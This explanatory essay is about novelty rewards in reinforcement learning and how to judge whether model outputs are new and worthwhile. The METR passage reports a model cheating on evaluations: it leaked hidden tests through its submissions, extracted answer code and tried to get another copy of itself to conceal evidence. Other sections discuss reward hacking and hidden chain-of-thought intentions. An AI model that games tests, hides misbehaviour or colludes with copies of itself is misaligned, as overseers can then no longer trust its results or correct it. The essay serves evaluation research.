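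OpenAI handled a later result differently. It says its model has proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Withholding the proof avoids giving the whole field another unchecked one, but it also prevents anyone outside the committee from finding a mistake.

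### A new solution or an exploit of the scorer?

Suppose the task is to write a program that counts the whole numbers from 1 to n divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. The tests use n = 30 and n = 99, for which the answers are 12 and 40. The policy might submit any of these programs:

- Program A counts the multiples and removes the overlap.
- Program B counts in blocks of 15.
- Program C contains a table with the answers 12 and 40.
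- Program D searches the computer for the test file and copies the answers from it.

All four programs pass, and a novelty measure might give D the highest score. C fails a new test with n = 1,000, where the answer is 401, but D may still pass by reading the new answer from the same file. To catch D, the evaluator has to run it where it cannot reach the answers, or inspect how it works. A and B pass the new test and still work without access to the answers because they solve the problem and do not depend on the scorer, so changing the scorer is a better test than judging how strange a program looks.

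Whether an unconventional answer should count as correct sometimes depends on what the task permits. Engländer and colleagues treated agents' failure to use a planted solution as a weakness, but in most evaluations using it would be cheating. An evaluator who wants to reward unexpected methods therefore has to decide beforehand what information and tools are off limits, or the decision may depend on whether the evaluator likes the result.

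METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to make this decision in its June tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Under METR's rules, a model cheats if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

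| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures measures how often the model solves tasks within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it did not cheat. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Counting them as successes measures the model's skill at obtaining a pass by any means. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

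The choice changes how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's result. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would appear far ahead of every other model, but METR believes, based on other evidence, that it is not. A researcher who counts exploits as novel solutions could overstate the benefit of a novelty reward in the same way.

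A model can learn exploits from supervised examples. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned six models on reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of RL, and their performance on the real task collapsed. Two of eight models trained with RL only also learned to hack, but their performance on the real task stopped improving rather than collapsing. Skipping SFT may therefore remove one source of exploits, but the study trained too few models to establish a difference, and models found exploits through RL without any examples.

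### Reasoning that is hard to read

When an answer is easy to check, the reasoning behind it does not have to be readable. In the Countdown puzzle, a program can evaluate the expression 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 regardless of how the model found it. In most other cases, someone has to read the model's reasoning, either to confirm that the argument is valid or to see whether the model exploited the test.

Both tasks become harder when the reasoning is difficult to follow, as in R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. A reviewer who can't follow a step has to reconstruct the argument to tell whether the step is a mistake or a new idea. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting unreadable papers is reasonable for a busy mathematician, but it discards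 correct results along with wrong ones.

A novelty bonus may make this worse because it can favour unusual wording. In Punjwani and Goldblum's explorers, it also came with a mild decline in how well the reasoning supported the answer. Rewarding clear reasoning to counter this can damage the evidence that reviewers need. For example, if training penalises a model for writing that it plans to read the hidden tests, the model may stop writing it and still read them.

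METR therefore welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

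A developer can leave the original reasoning unchanged and ask the model for a separate, readable explanation afterwards. Reviewers can check whether that explanation is a valid argument for the answer, which may be enough for a mathematical result. To tell whether the model exploited the scorer, they also need a record of what it did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, because the explanation may describe steps the model never took.

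## Judging whether an output is new and worth having

A solution can pass every check and still be centuries old, and a poem or research idea has no correct answer to check against. People therefore have to judge whether such outputs are new to the model, whether they are new to the world, and whether they are good.

An output can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. Suppose that after RL a model counts in blocks of 15 on the divisibility problem, which it never did before. The method works and is new to the model, but many teachers already know it. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found the words "unwavsystem" and "donsystem" in poems by the OLMo models. These words may be new to the world, but they are worthless. The models had probably chosen the token "system" where an apostrophe belonged.

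### What novelty signals leave out

The novelty signals that training programs use compare an output with something inside the training run.

| Signal | What the program compares the output with |
|---|---|
| Surprise | The probabilities of the policy or a frozen reference model |
| Visit counts and RND | Outputs from earlier in training |
| Embedding distance | Recent or simultaneous solutions to the same problem |
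| Groups of strategies | The other rollouts for the same problem |

None of these comparisons covers everything that people have already thought of. The model's probabilities come closest, because pretraining includes a large part of published text. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, argue that a trained model is in effect a compressed copy of its training data, so an output with low probability under the model is new as well as surprising. But compression loses detail, so a model may give a low probability to a theorem that appeared in its training data only once, in an old journal. The training data also lacks work that appeared after it was collected or that stayed in someone's notebook.

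A training program could compare every rollout with published work, but that would mostly catch copied wording. Recognising an old idea in new terms often takes a specialist, and no specialist can read millions of rollouts. In practice, people can check whether outputs are new to the world only after training, on a small selection.

### Scoring value and originality

Franceschelli and Musolesi propose a reward for tasks without a right answer. For a prompt x and an output y, it is

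score = λᵥ ln p(x | y) − λₒ ln p(y | x)

The first part of Franceschelli and Musolesi's formula stands for value and measures how easily the model could guess the prompt from the output. A poem that makes the prompt "a haiku about prison" easy to guess is probably a good example of one. The second part measures how surprising the output is, which they call originality. The weights λᵥ and λₒ set the balance between the two parts. The formula comes from mutual information, ln p(y | x) − ln p(y), which measures how closely an output y depends on its prompt x. They weight its two terms separately, rewrite ln p(y) with Bayes' theorem, and drop a term that is the same for every output.

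Language models rarely write a prompt after its answer, so the program appends a question such as "How would you describe this text?" and then measures the probability of the original prompt. It averages each part of the score over tokens and compares each token with the most probable one at that position. For example, if the model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the most probable token 0.4, the token contributes ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 to originality, while the most probable token would contribute 0.

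Originality varies more than value between outputs, so it can dominate the sum, much as an ungated novelty bonus can outweigh correctness. One remedy is to standardise the two parts separately, either within each batch or with running averages over all of training.

Franceschelli and Musolesi tested the score on poetry by training Llama3-8B with PPO. Llama3-8B is a base model, so these runs are RL without SFT. The prompt included a few example poems to show the model what to write. The researchers measured copying by the longest run of tokens that a generated poem shared with any of about 84,000 public-domain poems. The table shows results for combinations of style and tone that the model did not see in training.

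| Reward | Share of poems without garbled text | Score for line structure | Longest copied run, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 8 |
| Score as defined | 1.00 | 0.53 | 41 |
| Standardised within each batch | 0.40 | 0.27 | 6 |
| Standardised with running averages | 0.60 | 0.47 | 7 |

With the score as defined, the model kept to the form better but also copied more. A single poem determines the longest copied run, but the average run also rose, from 5.0 to 7.2 tokens. Standardising the parts of the score avoided the copying, but about half the poems then contained garbled text. So a reward that includes a term for originality can make a model's poems less original compared with existing poetry.

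They also tried the score on mathematics, starting from a Mistral model already trained with SFT on worked solutions. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.0% with the score alone and to 78.3% with a reward for correctness alone. The test has only 1,319 problems, so differences this small could be due to chance. On the harder MATH problems, every version trained with PPO scored slightly below the starting model.

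### Turning creativity into a game

*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) trains models on the word game Codenames to avoid scoring creativity directly. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue. A teammate, who sees only the board, guesses the targets. For example, the clue "platform" could link the targets "chair", "altar" and "stage".

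In half of the training examples the policy writes the clue, and a fixed copy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash does the guessing. In the other half, the policy guesses from a clue that comes with the board. The reward is

share of targets guessed − share of non-targets guessed − share of guesses that are not on the board

If there are four target words and four non-target words, and the guesser picks three targets and one non-target, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

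Deshpande and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 230 steps. The original checkpoints were already post-trained, although the paper calls them "base", so the experiment does not test RL without SFT. They then ran ten creativity benchmarks, with 23 measurements in total, and several reasoning tests. In one creativity test, the model lists ten words that are as unrelated as possible. It does this 100 times, and the third column below shows how many of the 1,000 words were distinct.

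| Starting model | Creativity measurements that improved | Different words, before and after | AIME 2024 accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 of 23 | 20.1%, 10.1% | 43.3%, 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 23 | 15.8%, 10.6% | 66.7%, 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 23 | 25.9%, 28.3% | 80.0%, 66.7% |

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the game makes small models more precise and the largest one more creative, but the evidence is weak. The largest changes on AIME amount to four of 30 problems, and many of the 8-billion-parameter model's creativity gains are tiny, such as a rise from 48.2 to 48.8 out of 100 for story writing. They also didn't run a comparison with a different verifiable task, so part of the effect may come from RL in general.

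The game may also demand less creativity than it seems to. At three of the four difficulty levels, all the targets come from one topic, so the topic's name is often a good clue, as "ocean" is for tide, wave and salt. A clue succeeds only if Gemini can connect it to the targets, which excludes nonsense but also any association that Gemini would not make.

### Rewards from a model wear out

Developers often train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. DeepSeek-AI trained one to judge the helpfulness of DeepSeek-R1's responses. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times in random order and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not favour responses just for being long.

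*DeepSeek-R1* reports a run in which the policy exploited the reward model, and the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The reward model's mistakes stay the same while the policy changes, so longer training gives the policy more chances to exploit them. DeepSeek-AI therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

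For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek-AI used supervised data from human annotators, followed by only a few hundred steps of RL. It describes scaling up RL without SFT on such tasks as an open problem. A novelty bonus makes this harder because a correctness gate for poems is only as reliable as the reward model that decides which poems pass, whereas a gate for mathematics problems can check outputs against a known answer.

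### Measuring variety in open-ended answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that should produce varied answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They wrote 100 of the prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different names count as the same.

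A classifier trained on 1,000 labelled pairs makes this decision. On 100 further pairs, its accuracy was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so it got at least a fifth of them wrong. Darling's reward used a classifier trained on the same labels.

A second measure, utility, combines variety with quality. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability p = 0.8, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing:

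utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and the sum includes only answers that differ from all earlier ones. Three answers with qualities of 8, 8 and 6 have a utility of 7.5 if all three differ, and 4.9 if the second repeats the first.

| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
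| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low score mostly reflects repetition. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but they were poor. The models are now old. All of them had been post-trained, so the benchmark does not show whether SFT or RL caused the repetition.

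Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published answers. But one person asked eight times would repeat the same car. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model should answer like one person or like a crowd depends on the use. When they kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models they tested gave answers almost as varied as the eight people's. Telling the model to be original or rewording the prompt helped only slightly.

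#### A dispute over sameness between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that answers from different models also resemble one another. It compares answers to real users' open-ended questions, both within and between models, and checks whether rewording a question changes the result. In its best-known example, models respond to "Write a metaphor involving time", and their answers reportedly fall into just two clusters.

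Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example with several methods, including clustering and labels for what each response compares time to. The results all contradicted the two-cluster description. They also object to using responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, even if they were written independently. They attribute much of the measured sameness to this effect, though some of it remains.

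Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion that only changes in training can solve the problem, because prompting reliably increased measured diversity. This is consistent with the result from *NoveltyBench* when earlier answers stayed in the model's context. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real. A fairer baseline would be answers from many people to the same prompt.

#### A million poems

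Matthews and Hamilton combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 16 models write roughly 1.13 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other patterns were characteristic of a single model family. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

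| Measure | Models | Published human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of word occurrences from the most common 1% of words | 46% to 62% | 25% |
| Share of rhyme occurrences from the most common 1% of rhyming pairs | 31% to 50% | 12% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. It used only 1,442 human poems, but about 70,000 from each model. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% is a longer list that covers more of the text. The human poems were also published work, which is a high standard.

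The models can use far more words than they normally do. Even Qwen3-4B, which had the smallest range, rhymed 3,794 different words. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy rather than incapable. Zhou and Li similarly found that a policy can stop producing certain openings but still complete solutions that begin with them. All 16 models had been instruction-tuned, and Matthews and Hamilton did not assess the quality of the poems.

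### Do judges prefer familiar work?

The way a reward uses a model judge could favour familiar work, although the examples here only give reason to expect this bias and don't measure it. Franceschelli and Musolesi's measure of value is higher when the model can easily guess the request from the poem, and "write a sonnet" is easier to guess from a conventional sonnet than from one that breaks the rules. The guesser in Codenames likewise favours associations it already has.

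A direct test would take pairs of outputs that people rate as equally good, one conventional and one unusual, and check whether a model judge consistently rates the conventional one higher. *Artificial Hivemind* reports a related comparison of model ratings with human scores, both for responses of similar quality and for responses on which people disagreed.

Human judgment is also an unreliable standard. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite a study in which non-expert readers preferred AI-generated poems to human ones, and a reply by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who called ChatGPT's poetry "incompetent and banal". Both could be right if casual readers enjoy clear, familiar poems that a critic finds dull. Deshpande and colleagues chose a game partly because people often disagree about what is creative, citing, for example, research on inconsistent peer review at a leading AI conference.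 An average rating can hide this disagreement. A poem that half the judges score 9 and half score 1 has the same average as one that everyone scores 5, but the first may be the more interesting discovery.

### Chess puzzles before expert judges

Google DeepMind had experts judge chess puzzles generated by a system trained with RL. The researchers trained several kinds of generative network on 4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then trained further with RL. They generated about 4 million positions, filtered them and sent the experts a booklet of selected puzzles. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) counts a puzzle as creative if its solution is surprising, challenging and beautiful. The theme can be familiar if its treatment is uncommon.

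According to *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), experts rated the puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than composed puzzles from books, and close to classic compositions. This is good evidence that the whole process can produce work that specialists value. It is weaker evidence about a typical output, because the booklet was a tiny selection from 4 million positions. If only one in 100,000 were excellent, there would still be 40 excellent positions.

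The ratings also don't isolate the effect of RL. That would require a second booklet, filtered in the same way, from the networks before RL. The networks learned from chess puzzles, not general text, so the result has limited relevance to RL on a base language model. Chess also has an advantage over poetry because a program can confirm that a puzzle has exactly one solution before anyone judges its beauty.

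### Who deserves credit for a discovery?

It can be hard to establish even who found a scientific result first. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a research group might reply that it had studied the system for years and had shared its findings with the model.

Their dispute would involve two questions. The first is who knew what first. Dated laboratory records could help settle this, but a search of published papers may not, because a group can work on something for years before publishing it. The second is what the model contributed. If the researchers supplied the main finding, the model may have done little more than restate it, but it may also have added a step they had missed.

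To separate these possibilities, an investigator would need the model's replies and everything the researchers gave it. It would also help to ask the same version of the model the same question without giving it the researchers' findings. If it reached the same result, that would be evidence that the model contributed more, provided the findings had not entered its training data some other way. A failure would be weaker evidence that it contributed less, because a single attempt can fail by chance.

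### A procedure for evaluating new work

An evaluator who wants to know whether a novelty reward produced anything new and worthwhile could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the prompts, the number of samples and the selection rule before generating anything. Apply the same rule to the starting checkpoint, to a model trained with the same RL but no novelty bonus, and to the model trained with the bonus. Otherwise, a better filter can look like a better model.

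2. Mix these outputs with human work on the same prompts and hide where each one came from. Remove titles, stock openings and formatting that would identify the source, and compare pieces of similar length.

3. Have judges score quality and novelty separately, preferably with different judges for each, and do not add the scores. With a combined score, a strange but useless output can match a sound and moderately original one.

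4. Use several judges, and report how much they disagree. If the scores of any two judges have a correlation of 0.3, the average of k judges should correlate with the average of k similar judges at 0.3k/(1 + 0.3(k − 1)). That is 0.63 for four judges and 0.81 for ten. The formula assumes that judges make independent mistakes, so adding more model judges may help much less than adding people. No model that supplied the reward should serve as a judge.

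5. Test novelty to the model by sampling the starting checkpoint many times and looking for the same idea. If it appears in none of 1,000 samples, the checkpoint produces it less than about 0.3% of the time, with 95% confidence.

6. For the best outputs, ask specialists to search the literature for the idea, including under older names and in neighbouring fields. The right conclusion from an unsuccessful search is that they found no precedent by a given date. If the result matters, also contact groups that work on the same question, because their unpublished results will not appear in any search.
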